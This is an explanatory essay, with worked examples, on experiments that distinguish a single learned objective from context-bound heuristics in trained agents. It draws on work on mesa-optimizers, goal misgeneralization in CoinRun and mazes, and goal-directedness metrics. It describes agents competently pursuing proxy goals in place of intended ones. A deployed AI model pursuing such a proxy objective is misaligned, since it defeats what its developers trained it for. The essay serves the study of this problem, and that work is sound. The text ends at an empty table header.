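# How to test whether a trained model has one learned objective or many context-bound heuristics

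## What the two hypotheses say and when a result can tell them apart

Developers train a neural network by choosing a score and letting an algorithm adjust the network until the score is high. Nobody writes down how the finished network, called the trained model, should work. It may have learned a single objective that steers everything it does, or many separate responses that together earn a good score without adding up to an objective.

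The difference matters to AI safety researchers because it affects what a model will do in situations its developers never tested. A model with one slightly wrong objective could pursue it skilfully in a new setting. A model with many separate heuristics is more likely to behave inconsistently there, and correcting one heuristic may leave the others unchanged.

### A maze with red doors

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy case that can illustrate most of the relevant terms. A program moves through mazes and gets 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red.

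The points are the reward. The program, or agent, is a neural network that takes in a picture of the maze, passes it through layers of arithmetic and outputs a move. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training adjusts to make moves that led to reward more likely. The activations are the intermediate results, which change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. The agent's policy is its whole rule for turning situations into moves. The training distribution is the range of mazes used in training and how often each kind appeared. Fine-tuning is training the finished agent a little more on a small, chosen set of mazes.

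Now suppose someone paints the doors blue and leaves some red balls around. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations the agent trained on and those it now meets. The agent might go to the blue door, as its designers intended. It might instead go to a red ball, in which case it has learned a proxy goal, one that coincided with the rewarded goal in training but differs from it. Competent pursuit of a proxy goal after a distribution shift is called goal misgeneralization, and experimenters have since produced it in real agents. The agent might also move around without competently pursuing any goal.

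### Three accounts of the same agent

A *unified objective* is one ranking of outcomes that guides a model's choices in every context. For the maze agent, it could be "touching something red is better than touching nothing red", regardless of the maze's size or how close the agent is to the start or end. The agent would choose its moves based on that ranking and what it can work out about the maze.

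*Context-bound heuristics* are learned responses that particular cues trigger without any part of the agent comparing outcomes. For example, an agent might step towards a red patch when it sees one, bear right at forks and turn when it faces a wall, because each habit tended to help during training.

Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known argument about when training will produce something like a single learned objective. They ask whether a network searches, which is a little different from whether it has one objective. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call a trained network of this sort a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective, and they contrast it with a network of highly tuned heuristics. They assume that search gives enough structure to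 expect a coherent objective, though they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

Their argument turns on how varied the environment is. Suppose it has N kinds of instance, each needing its own policy. Training has P bits of "optimization power" to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) of that budget. Whatever remains goes into tuning habits, and training has to spread it over all N instances, whereas the network can aim its own search at whichever instance is in front of it. The power applied to each instance is therefore

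(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If, for illustration, P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the best x is N/2, up to the limit of the budget. With 10 kinds of maze, the network should do 5 bits of search and rely on nearly 1,000 bits of heuristics tuned to each kind. With 200 kinds, it should do 100 bits of search and have nothing left for heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, which seems right, but it explains why we wouldn't expect an optimizer to emerge from training on tic-tac-toe, where a few rules are enough for perfect play. They also argue that a training process that favours short descriptions may favour a general procedure for solving mazes, because the full list of turns through one long maze is longer than the procedure. A training process that penalizes long computations pushes towards answers worked out beforehand.

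The intermediate hypothesis, *context-weighted goals*, is that the model has several goals, pursues each competently, and weights them differently depending on the situation. Alex Turner and others have argued for a view of this kind, called shard theory, in which a "shard" is a goal that becomes active in circumstances like those in which it once led to reward. A maze agent of this type might seek red things strongly when one is close and otherwise head for the corner where doors usually stood. It differs from a bundle of heuristics because it can pursue the same goal by different means. If the corridor to the corner is blocked, for example, it finds another. It differs from an agent with a unified objective because how it trades off the corner against a red thing changes with the situation.

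Shard theorists answer the argument from brevity by pointing out that a network can compress its goals as it compresses its plans, by learning a compact generator that produces a suitable goal for each situation. Brevity alone therefore does not favour one fixed objective. Critics reply that such a generator may just be a fixed objective under another description. Someone who wants to win will aim for checkmate in chess and for scoring in football, and we would naturally call winning the goal in both. The dispute is partly about words, but it is also about whether the local goals trade off against each other consistently, which an experimenter can check.

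### Why a good training score leaves the question open

Four maze agents can all end up at the red door in the training mazes for different reasons. One ranks reaching doors highest, another ranks touching red things highest, a third steps towards red patches out of habit, and the last switches between red things and corners. If they make the same moves in every training maze, their reward and any other measure computed from those moves will be the same. Testing them on ten thousand more mazes of the same sort would not tell them apart.

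In practice, networks seldom reach a perfect score, and their remaining mistakes can carry some information about what they learned. The training algorithm is also biased towards certain solutions, such as those with short descriptions. This bias can justify expecting one hypothesis more than the other before testing, but the test is still necessary.

### Some utility function fits any behaviour

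Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, meaning a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Showing that an agent's behaviour maximizes one is therefore not evidence that the agent has a unified objective. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates a construction that shows this, which Rohin Shah had used against the idea that rational consistency makes an AI system goal-directed. If a creature only twitches on the ground, we can define a utility function that equals 1 whenever the creature does exactly what it in fact does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. The creature maximizes this function perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about bottle caps, whose behaviour is optimal for the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

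An even simpler trick is to assign a *constant* utility function, one that rates every outcome the same. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, observe that anything is a best-responding agent for such a function. The description makes no false predictions because it rules out no behaviour. A similar problem arises when the agent cannot affect its goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse too limited to reach any cheese, for which seeking cheese looks the same as wandering at random.

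Grace accepts the construction but disputes what follows from it, because Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, while prediction depends on how probable each behaviour is. Grace also points out that an observer may be able to rationalize a system's actions even if its actual preferences are inconsistent. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. The first couple are happy to stay there, while the second can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look alike from outside, but the second will probably drive off eventually. This is a reason to examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, provided the internals contain anything worth calling a preference, which Grace does not assume.

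For behavioural tests, the remedy is to fix a restricted set of objectives before watching the agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) did this for a triangle moving around a grid. It allowed four goals, one for each of four coloured balloons, and compared them with mechanical rules that pick a move from the last move and the cell ahead. Most trajectories fit none of the four goals well, so a good fit is evidence that the triangle is pursuing that goal.

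The other hypotheses must be restricted in the same way, because a long enough list of heuristics can reproduce any behaviour, and so can a set of goals if the agent may switch between them at every step. Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals, but under their rule the probability of a switch at step t is 1/(t + 1), which is one in ten by the ninth step. An account with frequent switches therefore gets a lower probability.

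### How much a result counts

Once each hypothesis makes definite forecasts, the weight of a result R is the likelihood ratio:

P(R | unified objective) / P(R | context-bound heuristics).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model has a unified objective, divided by its probability if the model runs on heuristics. A ratio of 1 means the result doesn't support either hypothesis over the other. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of a unified objective over heuristics by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result.

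Suppose the maze agent is put in a somewhat larger maze, still with red doors, and reaches the door. An agent with a unified objective would probably do this, say with probability 0.9. An agent with heuristics would do it with probability, say, 0.6, because all the cues that trigger its habits are still present. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the success is only weak evidence for a unified objective. Someone who began at even odds should move to 60 per cent in favour of it.

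In a second test, the red door is behind glass, and the only route to it starts by walking away until the door is out of sight. No training maze was like this. An agent that ranks outcomes and can plan a route might reach the door with probability 0.8, perhaps, and one that steps towards red patches with probability 0.1, because it mostly gets stuck at the glass. Success is then 8 times as probable if the agent has a learned objective. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before the test, success raises the probability of a learned objective to 89 per cent. The test is discriminating because its result is much more probable under one hypothesis than under the other.

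| Result | P if unified | P if heuristics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the door in a larger maze | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Fails in the larger maze | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Reaches the door behind glass | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Fails to reach the door behind glass | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

By a common statistical convention, ratios below 3 are barely worth mentioning, those from 3 to 20 are positive evidence and those above 20 are strong evidence, so the glass test would not settle the matter alone. Ratios from independent results multiply, so it takes five at 1.5 to come close to one at 8. Five variants of the same easy maze are not independent, so their ratios can't be multiplied this way. The table also shows that passing the easy test is weak evidence, but failing it favours heuristics by 4 to 1, as long as the agent was able to pass.

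By this standard, the original test with the blue door and the red ball can be strong evidence about which objective an agent has, if it has one, but very weak evidence about whether it has one. The unified hypothesis covers several candidate objectives, so its forecast is an average over them. Suppose there are two candidates, doors and red things, with equal weight. A red-seeking agent goes to the ball with probability 0.95 and a door-seeking agent with probability 0.05, so the probability under the unified hypothesis is 0.5. Under the hypothesis that the agent has habits of stepping towards red, it might be 0.6. If the agent goes to the ball, the ratio of unified to habits is about 0.8, which barely favours habits. However, red things now have 95 per cent of the weight among unified objectives, so the unified hypothesis gives a sharper forecast for the next maze.

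With three hypotheses, each pair has its own likelihood ratio. An agent with context-weighted goals can also plan, and might reach the door behind glass with probability 0.7. Reaching the door would then favour a unified objective over context-weighted goals by only 1.14 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 over heuristics. To distinguish a unified objective from context-weighted goals, a tester has to make the agent choose between two goals, then change the surroundings without changing how hard either goal is to reach.

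These probabilities are invented, and in real cases they are judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* notes that where people disagree about likelihoods, each likelihood must be labelled to show whose it is. It also describes likelihoodists, who accept only ratios of completely objective likelihoods. Hardly any test of a neural network's goals would satisfy them, because nobody can calculate what an unspecified bundle of heuristics would do. A more modest rule is for experimenters to write down their forecasts under each hypothesis before running the test, so that readers can substitute their own probabilities.

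### Changing behaviour and failed behaviour

A model with a unified objective should behave differently in different contexts, because the best way to reach a fixed goal depends on the situation. People often mistake this variation for proof that there is no unified objective. An agent that always has the goal of reaching the red door may need to turn left in one maze and right in the next. If it turned left in every maze, it would look more like it was following a habit.

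Variation in behavior counts against a unified objective when the ranking itself reverses. For example, an agent might pick the red ball over the blue door in a small maze but the door over the ball in a large one, with both equally near and equally easy to reach each time. Even a reversal isn't conclusive, because an objective can depend on context. Grace considers a creature that values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days, and finds nothing inconsistent in it. Whether "red balls, but only in small mazes" counts as one objective depends on the list of objectives the tester drew up beforehand. If the list allows every such clause, any behavior fits some objective, even the twitching creature's.

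Incompetence is just as easy to misread. An agent that fails to reach the red door may have no goal of reaching it, or it may be bad at large mazes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a measure that keeps the two apart. They compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities, taking random action as the zero point:

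goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score within its abilities − random score).

In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a language model measures some blocks with a noisy instrument and then builds the tallest two-block tower it can. Suppose that a random pair of blocks averages 15 centimetres, the best pair reaches 18, and a model with this one's measuring skill could reach 17. If the model builds a 17-centimetre tower, it scores 1 and counts as fully goal-directed, even though a taller tower was possible. If it builds a 16-centimetre tower, halfway between the random average and what its skill allows, it scores 0.5. Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could achieve by testing its component skills separately, and the eight models they queried in March and April 2025 often fell short of that estimate. Most of the models estimated a block's height well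 when that was the whole task but much worse when it was one step in a larger task, so lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. The difference doesn't establish context-bound heuristics either, because the score measures pursuit of one goal that the experimenters assigned, and a model may neglect that goal while pursuing another.

The 4-to-1 ratio against a unified objective in the larger maze assumes that an agent with such an objective would fail only one time in ten. If the agent can't navigate mazes of that size, it might fail four times in ten even with a unified objective. The ratio would then be 1, and the failure wouldn't be evidence for either hypothesis. A tester can first check whether the agent can get through corridors of that length when the door is in plain view.

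## Scoring behaviour as goal-directed or mechanical

The probabilities given to the maze agent above were guesses. A computer can calculate them in a small enough world, and Orseau and colleagues did this for their triangle and four balloons. They fitted both goals and mechanical rules to one record of the triangle's moves, then compared how probable each account made the record. They call a system an agent if goals describe it better and a device if mechanical rules do.

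### Agents and devices

A device responds only to the cell ahead (a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons) and the direction of its last move, which makes 24 combinations. For each one, the method counts the moves the triangle has made there so far and gives the more frequent moves a higher probability. The first time a combination comes up, each move gets probability 1/4. If the triangle goes right every time, the probability of right rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

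Orseau and colleagues model an agent as making a best move towards its goal balloon with probability 1 − ε and a mistake with probability ε. A planning algorithm finds the best moves from every cell. Because ε is unknown, they average the probability of the agent's moves over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If every step has a single best move, a run of T best moves then has probability 1/(T + 1).

Suppose the triangle makes ten moves along a corridor towards the red balloon, with an empty cell ahead of it before each move and the other balloons behind it. The agent account gives these moves a probability of 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, where 1/4 is the chance that red is the goal. The device account gives them a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286. Orseau and colleagues start from even odds, so the odds are now 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent. A bend in the corridor would raise these odds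 further, because the device account starts again from 1/4 for each new combination the triangle meets there, while the agent account already predicts the turn from the goal.

Long records have tiny probabilities, so the papers report the negative natural logarithm of the likelihood. A lower score means a better fit, and a difference of d means odds of e^d to 1 in favour of the lower-scoring account. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent account scored 11.31 and the device account 18.16, which is about 940 to 1 for an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the scores were 37.48 and 18.01, or nearly 300 million to 1 for a device. The scores still favoured the agent account when a triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

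The odds look impressive partly because the device is so limited. It sees one cell ahead and remembers one move, whereas a heuristic in a neural network can respond to the whole picture. Orseau and colleagues also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network plays at a high level without any look-ahead. "It wants to win" describes the network much more briefly than a list of its weights would, so it is easy to describe as an agent even though it is entirely reactive. A good agent score is therefore evidence for a unified objective over simple, short-sighted rules, but hardly any evidence for one over a large set of well-tuned heuristics.

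### Checking the method on a misgeneralizing policy

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses this comparison to define goal misgeneralization. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in new surroundings and the agent account gives its behaviour a higher probability, on average, than the device account does.

They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, with every accessible cell as a candidate goal. Scripts, not a trained network, generated the paths. One script imitated a misgeneralizing policy by taking the shortest path to the cell where the goal used to be. Another imitated a policy that had memorized a single route. It started from a random cell and moved at random for up to 50 steps. If it reached the route, it followed the route to the end.

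| Path | Agent score | Device score | Odds of agent to device | Printed probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal, in its usual cell | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 | 0.9999 |
| To the old cell after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 | 0.9999 |
| Memorized route, new starting cell | 72 | 69 | 1 to 20 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 485 million to 1 | 0.9999 |

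The odds here come from the scores printed in the paper. For the misgeneralizing policy, the scores differ by 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, so the odds that it is an agent are e^15.9, or about 8 million to 1, which is a probability of 0.9999999. The paper's table truncates this to 0.9999, which makes the odds look like 10,000 to 1.

For the memorized route, the difference is 69 − 72 = −3. Since e^−3 is about 0.05, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of a device, and the probability of an agent is 0.047. The printed probability is 0.0674, which corresponds to odds of about 14 to 1 and a difference of about −2.6. Rounding could explain this discrepancy, because scores of 69.2 and 71.8 would print as 69 and 72.

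That result is less informative than it looks. Fifty moves picked at random from four directions score 50 × ln 4 = 69.3 under guessing, so the device account apparently did no better than guessing and won because the agent account did slightly worse. The check shows that the method can distinguish purposeful movement from aimless movement, but it did not include a competent bundle of heuristics, which is the harder case. Langosco and colleagues also concede that choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

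### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with mechanical rules. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it optimizes a utility function U than by guessing. For step-by-step decision problems it comes to

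MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, d is the option it takes, s is what it observes and n is the number of options. E is the average over what the system actually does. π_β is the predicted behaviour of an imperfect optimizer of U, and it is as random as possible for the average utility it achieves, which is what "maximum entropy" in the name refers to. For a single decision, the optimizer picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more reliably.

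In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. Utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 2, at which π_β also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Choosing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, so it scores 0.

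A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they take the measure to reflect how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative when performance is worse than random. The result does little harm to a search for a unified objective, since a goal of avoiding cheese also ranks outcomes.

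A bigger problem is that a mouse that turned towards the smell of cheese purely by reflex would also score 0.69. MEG doesn't compare the goal with a mechanical explanation of the behaviour, so a high score is evidence against random behaviour but not against heuristics. The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function covers. If it can cover the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is why MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

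### Allowing for ability

The ε in the agent account and the β in MEG both allow for mistakes, but neither distinguishes a system that can't do better from one that could but doesn't. The score that Everitt and colleagues use makes this distinction by dividing a model's gain over random action by the gain its abilities would allow. The difficult part is estimating the second gain.

For the two-block tower, the researchers first gave each model only the task of estimating one block's height and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors drawn from that record to the true heights of a set of blocks, picked the two that appeared tallest and recorded their true combined height. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the tower height the model should reach if it measures as carefully as it did when estimating height was its only task. Every model took fewer measurements per block in the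 larger tasks.

The models came out in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. This is some evidence of a trait that carries over between tasks, but all the tasks involved arranging blocks, and a general tendency to make an effort doesn't show that a model ranks outcomes. The forum post *GDM paper* points out that the method also needs tasks that split cleanly into subtasks. It calls the measure mostly saturated, since the best models of early 2025 already scored above 95 per cent.

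### Is goal-directedness objective?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system.

One of their objections concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want it now or be content to eat it later. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the recorded behaviour will often fit both versions. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues happens to illustrate this. They computed the best policy for reaching any of four squares in a grid, and it scored 18.9 against that goal but 35.4 against a utility function they fitted to its behaviour. The second score was higher because the policy always headed for the nearest squares, and a narrower goal predicted this better.

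One way to tell the two versions of the goal apart is to change the situation until they lead to different actions, for instance by swapping the cheese for another piece. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that such experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions, including optimal behaviour and perfect generalization to new environments. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these assumptions. But telling a unified objective from heuristics doesn't require identifying the goal that precisely, since a mouse that wants cheddar and a mouse that wants any cheese both have one objective.

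Rajcic and Søgaard also raise cases where the goal is missing or the agent can't affect it. If the grid contains no cheese, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every move is equally good. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest score available there, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is correct, but MacDermott and colleagues already acknowledge that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The likelihood ratio in these cases is 1, so the tester needs a different experiment. The capability-corrected score becomes 0 divided by 0, which is undefined and so can't be mistaken for evidence either way.

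Their objection about interacting agents is harder to answer. Suppose two mice are competing for one piece of cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that left may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the best response depends on which. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's reasoning, and the computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A tester can script one mouse and treat it as part of the environment, but the score then holds only for that script. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into the division between agents and devices.

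The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Orseau and colleagues already call their definition of agency relative and their probabilities subjective. A likelihood ratio is still objective enough to use, because two testers who agree beforehand on the goals, the rules and the priors will calculate the same odds from the same record.

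### One goal, no goal or several

Each of these scores compares pursuit of a goal with a goalless alternative, either a device or random action. They don't compare one goal with several context-weighted goals, and a system with several goals can be scored as either goal-directed or goalless.

In one record from Orseau and colleagues' data, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. The device account scored 64.5 and an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, where lower is better. If these were the only two accounts, we would call the triangle a device at odds of about a trillion to one. But an agent allowed to switch goals scored 30.3, much better than either.

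MEG can go wrong in the same way. A mouse might always go to the cheese when a lamp is on and to its nest, in the opposite direction, when the lamp is off. If the lamp is on half the time, the mouse's MEG for cheese is 0 overall, but 0.69, the maximum, when calculated for either lamp setting alone.

What is missing is a likelihood for context-weighted goals. The switching account doesn't supply it, because there the chance of a switch depends on the step number and not on the situation. A suitable form is

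P(moves | context-weighted goals) = Π_t Σ_k w_k(c_t) × π_k(a_t | s_t).

At step t, w_k(c_t) is the weight of goal k in the current context c_t, and the weights add up to 1. The other factor is the probability that an agent pursuing goal k would take action a_t in state s_t. We multiply the two factors for each goal, add the results over the goals, and multiply these sums over the steps. A unified objective is the special case in which the same goal has all the weight in every context.

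Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, fitted a model of this kind to ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth with 127 positions. A small neural network sets the weights from the history. On held-out records, the model with a single goal gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of 42 per cent. Three goals, which looked like finding water, going home and exploring, raised this to 52 per cent, and six raised it to 59 per cent. The weights can be made to shift gradually or jump, and *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) found that jumps predicted the behaviour of mice in a labyrinth better.

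These gains don't prove that the mice have several goals. Sheng and colleagues warn that the fit keeps improving as they add goals, even after the extra ones stop corresponding to anything recognizable. Their weighting network's input at each step also includes the move made at that step, so the weights can adapt to the move the model is supposed to predict. A fair test of a trained model would set the weights using only earlier information and score the predictions in contexts not used for fitting.

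Even a fair version of this scoring needs the right experiment to separate goals from reflexes. Suppose the mouse approaches the cheese in all ten trials with the lamp lit and retreats in all ten with it dark. If its only goal is cheese and its error rate is unknown, the likelihood of that exact sequence is about 1 in 3.9 million. With two goals and an unknown weight for each lamp setting, it is 1/11 × 1/11, or 1 in 121. That favours context-weighted goals over a fixed desire for cheese by 32,000 to 1. But a pair of reflexes, towards the smell in the light and away from it in the dark, also gets 1 in 121 if their strengths are equally unknown. The single objective "cheese when lit, nest when dark" gets 1 in 21, if the tester includes it among the hypotheses, because one unknown error rate covers all 20 moves. To separate goals from reflexes, the tester could block the direct path with a wall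 and leave a detour open. A mouse pursuing the cheese or the nest should take the detour, while a mouse with only the two reflexes should get stuck.

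## Whether misgeneralizing agents keep the same proxy goal through several changes

When an agent goes to the wrong place after one change, several proxy goals can usually explain it, and so can several sets of heuristics. If the agent ranks outcomes by one proxy goal in every context, that goal should also predict what it does after a second and third change. Heuristics can produce the same behavior while the cues that trigger them are present, but they should stop doing so once a change removes those cues. Testing one agent under several changes can therefore give larger likelihood ratios between the two explanations than testing it under a single change.

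This test grew out of experiments by Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents on games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates new levels, and then changed a feature that had stayed fixed throughout training.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right, with deadly obstacles in between. The level ends when the character dies, reaches the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps.

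Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, with the coin always next to the end wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent touched the visible coin more often than that, which may mean it was weakly drawn to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has memory. Averaged over 10 training runs, the agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so any attraction to the coin is unreliable at best.

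Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found a small gap of another kind while testing a proprietary remedy for goal misgeneralization in *CoinRun*. An ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a script that chose at random between rightward moves. With that many levels the gap isn't due to chance, but the agent is also better than the script at staying alive, which could explain the whole gap. The invisible coin is the better comparison because it holds the agent's skill constant. Armstrong and colleagues also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. This is stronger evidence than the percentages, because the agent could go no further right and still didn't turn round.

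In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to choose when an expert should supply a CoinRun agent's next move. Given the game image, this network chose the expert 11.4 per cent of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. Given only the agent's own activations from a late layer, it chose the expert 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent. Trinh and colleagues suggest that those activations don't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the second network could have left information about the coin unused, but if they are right, the coin isn't part of anything this agent ranks.

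Such networks can still learn to look for coins. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for misplaced coins much more reliably. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last 20 per cent of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

### Levels that distinguish a proxy from the true goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, gave an exact definition of the levels that matter here. Let R be the true goal and R′ the proxy, and let V^R(π; θ) be the average reward, with later rewards counting for less, that policy π earns in level θ under goal R. A level is *non-distinguishing* if

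argmax_π V^R′(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ),

which means that every best policy for the proxy is also a best policy for the true goal. A level is *distinguishing* by an amount C if some best policy for the proxy earns more than C below the maximum under the true goal. A CoinRun level with the coin at the end wall is non-distinguishing for "reach the coin" and "reach the end", and most levels with the coin elsewhere are distinguishing.

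The definition is deliberately one-sided. It depends only on whether pursuing the proxy reduces true reward, because training can't discourage the proxy otherwise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a related but symmetrical definition, in which a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution.

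Abdel Sadek and colleagues use their definition to prove that including a few distinguishing levels in training may not prevent misgeneralization. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most 0.01 of reward on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore produce that policy, even though it will do badly once most levels are distinguishing.

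In their experiments with a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner and a game with keys and chests, agents trained in the standard way kept misgeneralizing until about 10 per cent of training levels were distinguishing. In a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

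The same definition can compare two proxies if one replaces the true goal in it. Moving the coin distinguishes "reach the coin" from "reach the wall", but not "reach the wall" from "move right", because the wall is at the far right of an ordinary level.

### The permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues separated those two proxies by building levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. An agent whose goal is to be at the wall should stop there, or come back if it overshoots, while an agent that ranks positions by how far right they are should keep going. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and continued to the right.

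There were no exceptions in 114 runs, so the true rate of exceptions in such levels is probably below 3 per cent. But all the runs test the same learned behaviour, so they count as one reliable result, not 114 independent ones.

It is also a little unclear what a wall-seeking agent would do after reaching the wall. In training, reaching the wall meant reaching the coin, which ended the level, so the agent never learned what to do next. If its goal were to touch the wall once, it would have no reason to prefer any particular move afterwards. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a goal of staying at the wall, but weaker evidence against a goal of touching it.

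### The value estimate and the policy disagree

The network in these experiments has two outputs. The policy, or actor, gives a probability for each move. The value estimate, or critic, forecasts how much reward will follow from the current situation. Both use the same image-processing layers.

The value estimate is used to train the policy, not to pick moves. The training algorithm makes a move more likely if the outcome is better than the estimate and less likely if it is worse. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the estimate influences the policy even when the two are entirely separate networks.

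Langosco and colleagues first tested what affects the value estimate by comparing its average on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also traced which pixels affected the estimate most, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did.

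In the levels with a permeable wall, the value estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall. The policy then moved the character through the wall, away from the position where that estimate was highest. So the value estimate tracks being at the wall while the policy tracks moving right, and neither tracks the coin.

This disagreement would be surprising if the network stored one goal and both outputs drew on it. Suppose its probability would be 0.05 in that case, whereas it might be 0.5 if training shaped each output separately, using whatever features served that output best. The disagreement would then favor separate shaping over a shared goal by 10 to 1.

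The disagreement is much weaker evidence against the policy having a goal of its own. In training, reward always arrived at the end wall, so an accurate forecast of reward should peak there whatever the policy is pursuing. We should therefore expect the disagreement about equally whether the policy has the single goal of moving right or is made of habits. If it has that single goal, the agent still has a unified objective, because the value estimate does not select actions after training. The result does undermine the practice of inferring an agent's goal from its value estimate, which would have given the wrong answer here.

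### What each account of CoinRun predicts

Langosco and colleagues describe the policy's proxy as "move right". The agent could have this as a goal, ranking positions by how far right they are and choosing moves accordingly. It could instead have learned a few responses to local visual cues, such as running right over open ground and jumping at crates, gaps and monsters.

The table compares these two readings with "reach the coin" and "reach the wall". "Held" or "failed" marks a prediction that experimenters have tested.

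| Change | Reach the coin | Reach the wall | Move right | Respond to local visual cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
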